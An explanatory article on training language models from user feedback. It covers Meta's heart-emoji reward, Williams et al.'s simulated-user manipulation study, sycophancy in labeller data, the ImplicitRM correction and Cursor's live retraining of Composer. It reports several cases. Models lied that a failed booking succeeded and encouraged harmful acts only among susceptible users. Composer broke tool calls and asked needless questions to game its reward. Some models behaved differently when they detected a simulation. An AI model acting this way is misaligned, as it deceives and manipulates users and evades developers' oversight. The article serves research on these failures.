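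A different user signal, the words in shoppers' search queries, did work. Kreutzer and colleagues collected 164,065 cases in which a Spanish-speaking shopper searched eBay and clicked on a translated product title. They rewarded the translation system for using the shopper's own words. For example, someone who searched for a bicycle "candado" (lock) had seen a title that used "cerradura", so the reward favoured "candado". The translated titles contained 68% of the query words, compared with 63% after ordinary training on the same kind of data. BLEU hardly changed, at 34.52 compared with 34.39.

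The improvement is modest, and it is on the measure that the training rewarded. But unlike star ratings, the shopper's search words could not be affected by the photograph or the delivery, because the shopper chose them to find a product, before seeing the translation.

### Training on hearts at Meta

The best evidence from real chatbot users comes from the Meta AI system that learned from heart emojis. Han and colleagues chose hearts because they were the rating most closely associated with users returning. New users whose share of hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. This correlation doesn't show that hearts cause people to return, since people who enjoy a chatbot may do both.

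Hearts are so rare that the team had to raise their share of the training data artificially, to 10% of a million examples. The researchers used the resulting reward model to score ten versions of the chatbot on 10,000 prompts. The scores had a correlation of 0.95 with how the rate of hearts changed when real users tried those versions. However, none of the ten had been trained to earn hearts, and a score that is accurate for such models can be a poor measure of a model that has been trained to raise it.

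The team then trained three versions of a Llama model, varying only the weight on predicted hearts and keeping the weights on helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) fixed. Users received one of the three at random, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts from users | Baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | Baseline | −4% | −16% |
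| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% rise is small in absolute terms, at about 128 hearts per 100,000 messages instead of 100. The smaller increase is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%.

OpenAI suspected that adding a signal from users had pulled GPT-4o away from what the other signals rewarded. In a controlled experiment, adding a user signal had this effect. Helpfulness and the safety score both fell, even though the weights of the other signals had not changed.

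The goodbyes are a clear case of reward hacking. People often send a heart to close a conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely to receive one. The version that gave hearts the highest weight learned to end conversations for no reason. When one user typed gibberish several times, it said goodbye each time. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

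Most visibly, the chatbot became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. This change may be harmful. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that such training made wrong answers 7.6 percentage points more common on ordinary questions and 11.0 points more common when the user had stated a belief.

Han and colleagues limited the damage by trying several weights and judging 0.1 to be a reasonable balance. As a better method for later work, they suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when an answer already scores well on helpfulness, so that a cheerful goodbye to someone who still needs an answer would get no reward.

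### Models that learned to manipulate a few users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) looked for harmful behaviour, using simulated users so that nobody would get hurt. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training. In each round, other language models played users who talked to it and gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers retrained it on these ratings. The training method learns from single answers marked good or bad, so it doesn't need comparisons between answers.

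The researchers chose four situations in which they expected trouble. In one, a user wanted to book a flight, but the booking tool failed with an error the user couldn't see. Honest reports of the failure earned poor ratings, and within a few rounds the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, users of a therapy chatbot wanted encouragement to take drugs or commit violence, and the model learned to give it. In the other two, the model learned to play down the risks of a harmful choice and to agree with extreme political views.

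These users all rewarded bad answers, which is unrealistic for therapy, so the researchers repeated the test with a group in which only 2% did. The model learned to recognise the 2% from their background information and encouraged only them, while it gave everyone else appropriate advice. A developer who compared average ratings or read a small sample of conversations would probably notice nothing, and standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model.

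Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data, up to three quarters of the total, hardly reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Having an AI judge remove harmful conversations before training worked better in some situations. In the booking task, the model stopped lying but learned to talk people out of travelling, for example by mentioning bad weather at their destination.

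The experiment shows what training on ratings can produce, but it doesn't measure how often this happens. The researchers designed the situations, and the background information they gave the model described the susceptible users as gullible, although results were similar without these descriptions. They found the same pattern in Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, but all these models are old and small by 2026 standards.

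Later work makes the targeting more plausible. A model needs information about users to treat them differently, and memory features now supply it. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 3,298 messages designed to elicit agreement with a doubtful claim. Placing a profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. A long conversation with a different person also raised it, while long impersonal text lowered it slightly. The users were synthetic, and nobody had trained these models to exploit them, but the effect fits OpenAI's remark that memory sometimes made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse.

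### Do hired labellers avoid the problem?

Hired labellers also like agreement, though less consistently. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three collections of human comparisons and used an AI grader to score how much each answer validated the user. They took the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more validating answer and subtracted the share in which people preferred the less validating one.

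| Who compared the answers | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|
| Users of Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Crowdworkers playing the user, for Anthropic | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Annotators in five countries, for Community Alignment | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

All three groups leaned towards validation overall, but much of that was legitimate because the user was right. When the user's moral claim or account of a conflict was wrong, people judging their own conversations on Chatbot Arena strongly favoured validation, while paid annotators barely favoured it or preferred some resistance. When more was at stake, the preference for validation grew among Chatbot Arena's users and shrank among Anthropic's crowdworkers.

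This supports the idea that hired labellers give some protection against flattery, but doesn't prove it, because the collections also differ in their prompts, their models and the questions people answered. Chatbot Arena's users also compared two answers, whereas a thumbs-up rates only one.

Williams and colleagues point out another advantage of hired labellers. A model in training usually has no information about the labeller who will judge its output, so it can only learn what works on labellers in general and can't adapt to that person's weaknesses.

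However, even a slight general preference can matter, because reinforcement learning amplifies it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how a bias in comparisons passes through the reward model into behaviour. As *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises it, agreement increases roughly when, among the answers the model already tends to write, those that endorse the user's view score higher on average.

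The formulas behind InstructGPT show how large the effect could be. Suppose labellers choose the agreeing answer 51% of the time and the answers are otherwise equal. The reward model then learns a gap of 0.04 between their scores. The objective with the KL penalty reaches its maximum when training multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is its score, and rescales the results to add up to 1. With $\beta$ at 0.02, the odds of the agreeing answer grow by a factor of

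$$e^{0.04/0.02}=e^{2}\approx 7.4$$

A model that agreed half the time would then agree 88% of the time. The actual shift should be smaller, because real training runs stop before reaching this maximum and real answers differ in many other ways. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proposes a training method that prevents agreement from rising but otherwise keeps the model as close as possible to the one ordinary training would produce.

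A model can also be sycophantic before it has learned from any ratings or comparisons. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models after each stage of training. They measured how often the model dropped a correct answer when challenged, how often it adopted the user's opinions, and how often it was too soft when giving personal advice. After supervised fine-tuning, every model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of its score after training on preferences. The preference stage raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

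Later training did make one of the three models, OLMo 3, more sycophantic. It sided with the user's opinion in 80% of cases after supervised fine-tuning and 94% in the final version. Yang and colleagues didn't test thumbs-up ratings as a reward, so their results don't rule out that the ratings contributed to GPT-4o's sycophancy. But the results suggest that removing the ratings would have left GPT-4o with whatever sycophancy it had learned earlier. OpenAI restored the previous version because it was more balanced, which doesn't mean it was free of sycophancy.

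### Correcting for people who don't react

*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes ImplicitRM, a method that aims to keep user signals, such as copying an answer, but remove their bias. A copy suggests that the user liked the answer, but the absence of a copy is only weak evidence that they didn't. People often copy a useful fact but rarely copy a friendly chat, even one they enjoyed. A reward model that counts every uncopied answer as bad will therefore learn to undervalue friendly chat.

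The method treats a copy as the result of two hidden facts:

$$Y = Y^{*}\times T$$

Here $Y$ is 1 if the user copied the answer and 0 otherwise. $Y^{*}$ is 1 if the user liked it, and $T$ is 1 if the user was inclined to act on their opinion. Users copy an answer only if they liked it and were inclined to act. An uncopied answer can have three explanations: the user liked it but wasn't inclined to act, disliked it and would have copied a better one, or disliked it and wouldn't have copied anything.

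ImplicitRM trains one network to estimate $p$, the chance that a user likes a given answer, and another to estimate $q$, the chance that they are inclined to act. If nobody copied the answer, the chance that the user liked it anyway is

$$\frac{p(1-q)}{1-pq}$$

Suppose $p$ is 0.6. For a factual question, where $q$ might be 0.9, the formula gives a 13% chance that the user liked the answer, so the missing copy is strong evidence against it. For a chat, where $q$ might be 0.2, the chance is 55%, so the missing copy is very weak evidence. Training counts the chat as 55% liked and 45% disliked instead of bad, updates both networks, and repeats the calculation.

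Wang and colleagues tested the method on three public datasets in which people had already judged the answers. They hid most of the positive judgements to imitate users who don't react, then measured how much of the variation in the true judgements each reward model could explain. Reward models that counted every missing reaction as negative explained 12%, 15% and 55% on the three datasets, while ImplicitRM explained 31%, 52% and 79%. The best of the other correction methods came close, with 28%, 48% and 75%. A model trained with ImplicitRM's rewards also resisted harmful requests better.

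The mathematical guarantee that the method is unbiased holds if the estimated probabilities of the different explanations are correct, but the developer doesn't know the true probabilities. Copy rates give only the product of $p$ and $q$. If users copy 6% of a certain kind of answer, they might like 60% of those answers and copy a tenth of the ones they like, or like 10% and copy 60% of the ones they like. The networks have to separate these cases using patterns across many prompts, and real logs don't record which explanation is correct, so they can't be used to check whether the networks succeeded.

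Real reactions, such as the hearts at Meta, are also much rarer than in the tests, where at least 10% of satisfied users reacted.

Chang and colleagues avoid part of this problem by using a signal that nearly every reader gives. They recorded the mouse movements and, through webcams, the gaze of 59 paid workers as they read chatbot answers. A reward model given only the text was 55% accurate at predicting which of two answers a worker preferred, hardly better than guessing. Accuracy rose to 64% with mouse and gaze data. Mouse data helped most with long answers, which people have to scroll through. A developer could record mouse movements from far more users than will ever press a rating button, though many would object to being watched this closely, and time spent on an answer may reflect confusion as well as interest.

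ImplicitRM also assumes that every positive reaction means the user liked the answer, and this assumption matters most for a case like GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues name accidental clicks as an exception and leave them to future work. But the users who enjoyed GPT-4o's flattery meant their approval, so a perfect correction would have measured that approval more accurately and still rewarded the flattery.

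## Cursor's Composer: retraining on user behaviour every few hours

Programmers judge an AI coding tool by keeping the code that helps them and deleting the rest, without pressing a rating button. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains its models on this behaviour and can give users a retrained version within hours. Its deployment feedback loop and its reinforcement learning are therefore almost the same process. SpaceX bought the company in August 2026, and the editor has been called Grok Build since November 30, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). Cursor's accounts of its training predate the name change.

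### Tab, the first version of the method

Cursor began with Tab, a small model that predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it. The programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jain (2025) explains in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the model handled over 400 million requests a day, which gave Cursor a large record of accepted and rejected suggestions.

A wrong suggestion interrupts the programmer, so the model also has to learn when to suggest nothing. GitHub's Copilot once handled this with a separate filter that hid suggestions with a low score. Cursor trained the model itself to hold back, using a reward that Jain illustrates with a simplified version. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

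$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25$$

This is positive only when $p$ is above 25%, so a model that maximises the reward makes no suggestion below that level. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If the old model showed 100 suggestions and users accepted 25, the new one would show 79 and users would again accept about 25, assuming the 28% is a relative increase. Rejections would fall from 75 to 54. The model seems to have improved mainly by showing fewer unwanted suggestions.

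### The five-hour cycle

Composer does more than Tab. It is an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code across a whole project in response to a request. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues announced in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor was now retraining Composer in a similar way. One cycle has five steps:

1. Cursor serves the current version to users, and software in the editor records how they respond to its work.
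2. Cursor's systems collect billions of tokens from these interactions and convert the responses into reward signals.
3. The training software calculates how to adjust the model's weights and updates them.
4. Cursor runs the new version on its evaluation sets to check for significant regressions. One of them is CursorBench, a set of tasks from its own engineers' coding sessions.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version and starts collecting again.

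The whole cycle takes about five hours. Cursor releases new versions through Auto, the setting in which it chooses the model for the user, so a programmer could use several versions in one day without knowing it.

Nobody diagnoses individual failures as part of the cycle. A bad edit lowers the reward, and the update makes similar edits less likely, whatever was wrong with them. People at Cursor do diagnose problems, but usually when a measurement looks odd across many conversations, and they may then fix the reward instead of the model.

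Cursor also trains Composer in simulated coding sessions, which reproduce the computer well but not the programmer. A simulated programmer may be more patient than a real one, or explain a request more clearly. Live training avoids this error by using Composer's interactions with real programmers.

### Why the data must be fresh and the batches large

Both Tab and Composer depend on on-policy data, which comes from the same version that is being trained. Jain gives the formula behind Tab's updates:

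$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=E_{s\sim P,\;a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big]$$

$J$ is the average reward of a model with weights $\theta$, $s$ is the state of the user's code, $a$ is what the model does, and $R$ is the reward for $a$. The gradient $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ is the direction in which to move the weights to make $a$ more likely. The average $E$ is over actions the current model would take. After an update, the old records come from a slightly different model, so the formula no longer holds exactly for them.

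Suppose a version of Composer often deletes comments from people's code, users put them back, and one update makes the habit rare. If Cursor trained on the same records again, it would keep discouraging a habit the model had almost lost, and the next version might fail to delete comments even when asked. Jackson and colleagues give this kind of overshooting as a reason to avoid old data. Hancock and colleagues found only a small advantage for fresh corrections, but their chatbot learned by imitating the corrections, not from rewards.

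Fresh data is still noisy. An edit may disappear because it was bad, because the programmer changed plans, or because the task was too hard for any model. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplies computing infrastructure for Composer's training, explains how simulation reduces this problem. In simulation, the model can attempt the same task 16 or 128 times, whereas with a real user it gets only one attempt. If 12 of 16 attempts succeed, the task was possible, and training can favour whatever the successful attempts did differently.

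Cursor has to average out the noise over many users instead. Suppose people keep 70% of one kind of edit and 71% of another. With 1,000 examples of each, chance would typically shift the measured difference by about 2 percentage points, enough to hide the real 1-point difference. With 100,000 of each, the shift would typically be about 0.2 points. This could also limit Cursor's plan to tailor Composer to particular organisations, since a single company produces much less data.

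Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, says in the same interview that waiting for users also leaves the GPUs idle for long periods, because training can't continue until the new version has produced enough data. He adds that a model has to be good before live training can start, since people won't use a bad one and so won't provide feedback.

### What the A/B test found

Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5, a version from February 2026, by comparing models in an A/B test.

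| Measure | Change | What Cursor leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's edit persists in the codebase | +2.28% | How long an edit has to last, and how much of it |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% | How Cursor recognises dissatisfaction |
| Latency | −10.3% | Whether the model wrote less, took fewer steps or gained speed in some other way |

All three changes are in the right direction, but Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes, confidence intervals or starting rates. They also don't say how long the test ran, how many updates separated the two models, or whether the percentages are relative or absolute.

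If the percentages are relative and 10% of replies previously drew a dissatisfied follow-up, the new rate would be 9.69%, or about three fewer complaints per 1,000 replies. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change that small, Cursor would need roughly 140,000 independent replies from each version. It probably has enough traffic for that, so the result may well be statistically sound. But replies to the same programmer aren't independent, and nobody outside the company can check the result without the figures.

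The measures may also overlap with the reward. Cursor derives part of the reward from the model's edits, and Cassano describes looking for signs that a user was "happy or sad" about an output, but he declined to give details of the reward. If it included lasting edits and dissatisfied messages, the A/B test mainly confirmed that training had improved what it rewarded, as with GPT-4o. A stronger test would have had independent programmers review code from both versions without knowing which version wrote it.

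### Broken tool calls

Composer acts by calling tools, for example to read a file or run a command, and a call fails if its format is invalid. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls from its training data. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because this let it escape the penalty for failing.

Suppose, for illustration, that success earns 1 and failure earns −1. On a task with a 20% chance of success, an honest attempt has an expected reward of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. Breaking the call is the better choice, because the example is then discarded and has no effect on training, which is equivalent to a reward of 0.

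The model didn't need to understand the rule to learn this, because penalties for failed attempts made ordinary attempts at hard tasks less likely. The probabilities of everything the model might write add up to 1, so other outputs, including broken calls, became more likely. No penalty then made the broken calls less likely.

Jackson and colleagues don't say how Cursor noticed the problem. Cursor fixed it by keeping the broken calls and counting them as negative examples. If a broken call now receives −1 in the invented example, an attempt at −0.6 is again the better choice.

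Simulated training can have a similar fault. Snowflake's *Arctic-SWE* describes systems that respond to a malformed call with a hint and let the model continue. If the task then succeeds, the malformed call is rewarded too. Snowflake's researchers changed their system to stop at the first invalid call and give no reward. They also found that the software that reads the calls often repaired malformed ones silently. When they ran 13 deliberately malformed calls through four public training frameworks, most still worked.

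### Questions instead of edits

In the other hack, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a clarifying question. Its reward depended partly on its edits, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. This hack was harder to recognise because asking clarifying questions is often desirable.

Asking a question is sometimes right, as when the parent didn't state the strength of the fever syrup. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous. But a needless question wastes the time of a programmer who has explained exactly what to change, and the reward didn't account for that wasted time.

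Tab's reward has the same structure, with 0 for doing nothing, and it produces the intended behaviour there because a user who hasn't asked for a suggestion loses little when Tab shows nothing. A Composer user, however, has made a request. Suppose a kept edit earns 1, a rejected edit −1 and a question 0. The model should edit only if the user is more than 50% likely to keep the result. If a question earned −0.3 instead, the threshold would fall to 35%, and the model would attempt more of the work.

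The model in this example would still make its safer edits, but Cursor's actual reward was worse. Jackson and colleagues report that a quirk in the reward, which they don't explain, meant the incentive to avoid edits never reversed, and that the editing rate would have fallen steeply if nobody had intervened. Cursor noticed the decline by monitoring how often Composer edited code, and changed the reward to stabilise the rate. It hasn't published the new formula.

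This hack also makes the A/B result harder to interpret. If a model avoids risky edits, a larger share of the edits it does make will persist, even if it has become no better at programming. Cursor doesn't say whether it ran the test before or after this repair, or whether the editing rate changed during the test.

### Do real users make cheating harder?

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training gives a model more ways to exploit the reward but makes it harder to get away with doing so. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users want their work done and will object. If the reward captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model, so each attempted hack exposes a flaw in the training that developers can fix.

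Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes simulated tasks in which the model had to rebuild a feature deleted from a program. In one, it worked out part of the missing code from a leftover cache file. That trick would rarely help a programmer who wanted a new feature. Cassano also reports that a model can sometimes tell that it is in a simulation and tries tricks there that it doesn't use in production. Training in production removes the difference between the two settings.

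But the argument assumes that the reward captures what users want, and reward hacking occurs where it doesn't. Neither of Cursor's examples shows users stopping a hack. When Composer broke a tool call, the data pipeline discarded the example, so the user's annoyance couldn't affect training. Cursor caught the needless questions by watching the editing rate, and could have done the same in a simulation. Its staff found the cache trick using automated monitoring tools, without help from users.

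Users can only object to problems they notice. Programmers notice more than most users because faulty code often fails when they run it. Cursor's method may therefore work better for code than hearts did for Meta's chatbot. But a security hole can go unnoticed in a working program for months, and the edit that introduced it will count as one the user kept.

### How it differs from RLHF and from simulated training

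In live training, users judge the model's answers through their behaviour as they work. Cursor records this behaviour and uses it to update the model's weights. Nobody ranks the answers, and Cursor hires no labellers to judge them. Live training is therefore reinforcement learning on user signals inside a deployment feedback loop, rather than RLHF.

Cursor hasn't disclosed whether it uses a learned model to interpret users' reactions to Composer, although recognising a dissatisfied message probably requires one. A code-completion model can be trained without one. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation of Tab's training that uses the user's acceptance or rejection of each suggestion as the reward. Pressing Tab counts as acceptance, while making some other edit or letting ten seconds pass without pressing Tab counts as rejection.

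Most of Composer's abilities come from sources other than user behaviour. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by Cursor's research team, describes how the company started with Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Cursor trained it further on code and then used reinforcement learning in simulated sessions. It rewarded correctness, brevity and good engineering practice, as well as style and communication, and penalised bad habits such as writing a to-do list and leaving it unfinished.

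| | InstructGPT's RLHF | Composer 2 in simulation | Composer with live users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Customers' earlier prompts | Coding tasks that Cursor prepares | Whatever users ask for |
| Attempts used for each update | Answers that no person reads | Several at the same task | One per request |
| Reward | A model trained on labellers' rankings | Scores for the code and the agent's behaviour | Users' reactions |
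| Cost of a bad attempt | Computing time | Computing time | A user's time, and perhaps their code |

Live training has no reward model like InstructGPT's to stand in for people, so every update needs new reactions. This makes training slower but keeps the reward based on real users' responses.

On CursorBench, Composer 2 scored 61.3%, compared with 44.2% for Composer 1.5 and 36.0% for the original Kimi K2.5. These gains can't be compared directly with the 2.28% rise in lasting edits, but they fit Dzhulgakov's description of live training as "the cherry on top".

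Later announcements reveal little about whether the live retraining continued. The technical report on Composer 2 covers only the simulated training, though Cassano confirmed in his interview that Cursor was also training on live users. Cursor's May 2026 announcement of Composer 2.5 describes 25 times as many synthetic tasks as before and doesn't mention live retraining. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), SpaceX's AI division trained Grok 4.5 "alongside Cursor", which leaves unclear what Cursor's users contributed.

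Other companies also update their coding models repeatedly, but a five-hour cycle is unusual. GitHub uses reinforcement learning for Copilot's next edit suggestions and reports several major updates since the feature launched, a pace closer to that of ordinary named releases.

### When the verdict arrives too late

In March 2026, Composer usually received feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work for longer in the background and get feedback from the user only every few hours or less often. There should then be less feedback, but it should be clearer because the user will judge a finished piece of work instead of a single edit.

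Long tasks conflict with a short retraining cycle. If a task takes eight hours and Cursor replaces the model every five, the user's verdict will arrive after the version that began the task has been replaced. Cursor can wait for the verdict or train on older data. Cassano shortened the interval to make training more stable, but expects to lengthen it again because of this problem.

It is also hard to tell from late feedback which step went wrong, because an agent may make hundreds of tool calls and a single thumbs-down applies to all of them. When training Composer 2.5, Cursor addressed this by adding hints at the point of a mistake. If the model had called a tool that didn't exist, the hint listed the available ones. The model then learned from the hint in much the same way as JD.com's shopping assistant learned from customers' complaints.

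### Five hours to find a fault

If Cursor ran its five-hour cycle continuously, it could release almost five versions a day. OpenAI took about three days to recognise that its April 2025 version of GPT-4o was sycophantic, which is enough time for Cursor to release 14 versions.

Frequent retraining also has safety advantages. A fix can reach users the same day, and if behaviour changes suddenly, only a few recent updates are likely causes. The tests Cursor runs before each release should catch a version that has become clearly worse at programming. Cursor has also developed tests for subtler problems, such as editing code when the user only asked a question.

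Gradual decline is harder to catch. Suppose every update makes the model's code slightly harder to maintain and lowers a quality score by 0.05 points. No ordinary test would detect that difference between consecutive versions, so each would pass. After a month at full speed, or 144 releases, the score would be about 7 points lower. A developer can detect this by also comparing each new version with a fixed one from weeks earlier. Cursor found the needless questions by tracking the editing rate over time, but it hasn't said whether it makes such comparisons for code quality.

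The tests also need checking. The newsletter post *Model Drop*, by handyai, reports that Grok 4.5's training data accidentally included an earlier copy of Cursor's code. This gave the model an unfair advantage on CursorBench, and Cursor withdrew the scores. An automatic check before release would have counted the inflated score as a good result.

Some harm appears too late for any pre-release test to catch. Suppose Composer writes a search page that lets an attacker read the whole customer database. The page works, so the programmer keeps it and the model receives a reward. If someone discovers the flaw three months later, Cursor may already have released more than 400 newer versions, all built on one that was trained on that reward. To find such flaws sooner, Cursor would have to pay security experts to review a random sample of the code that users kept.
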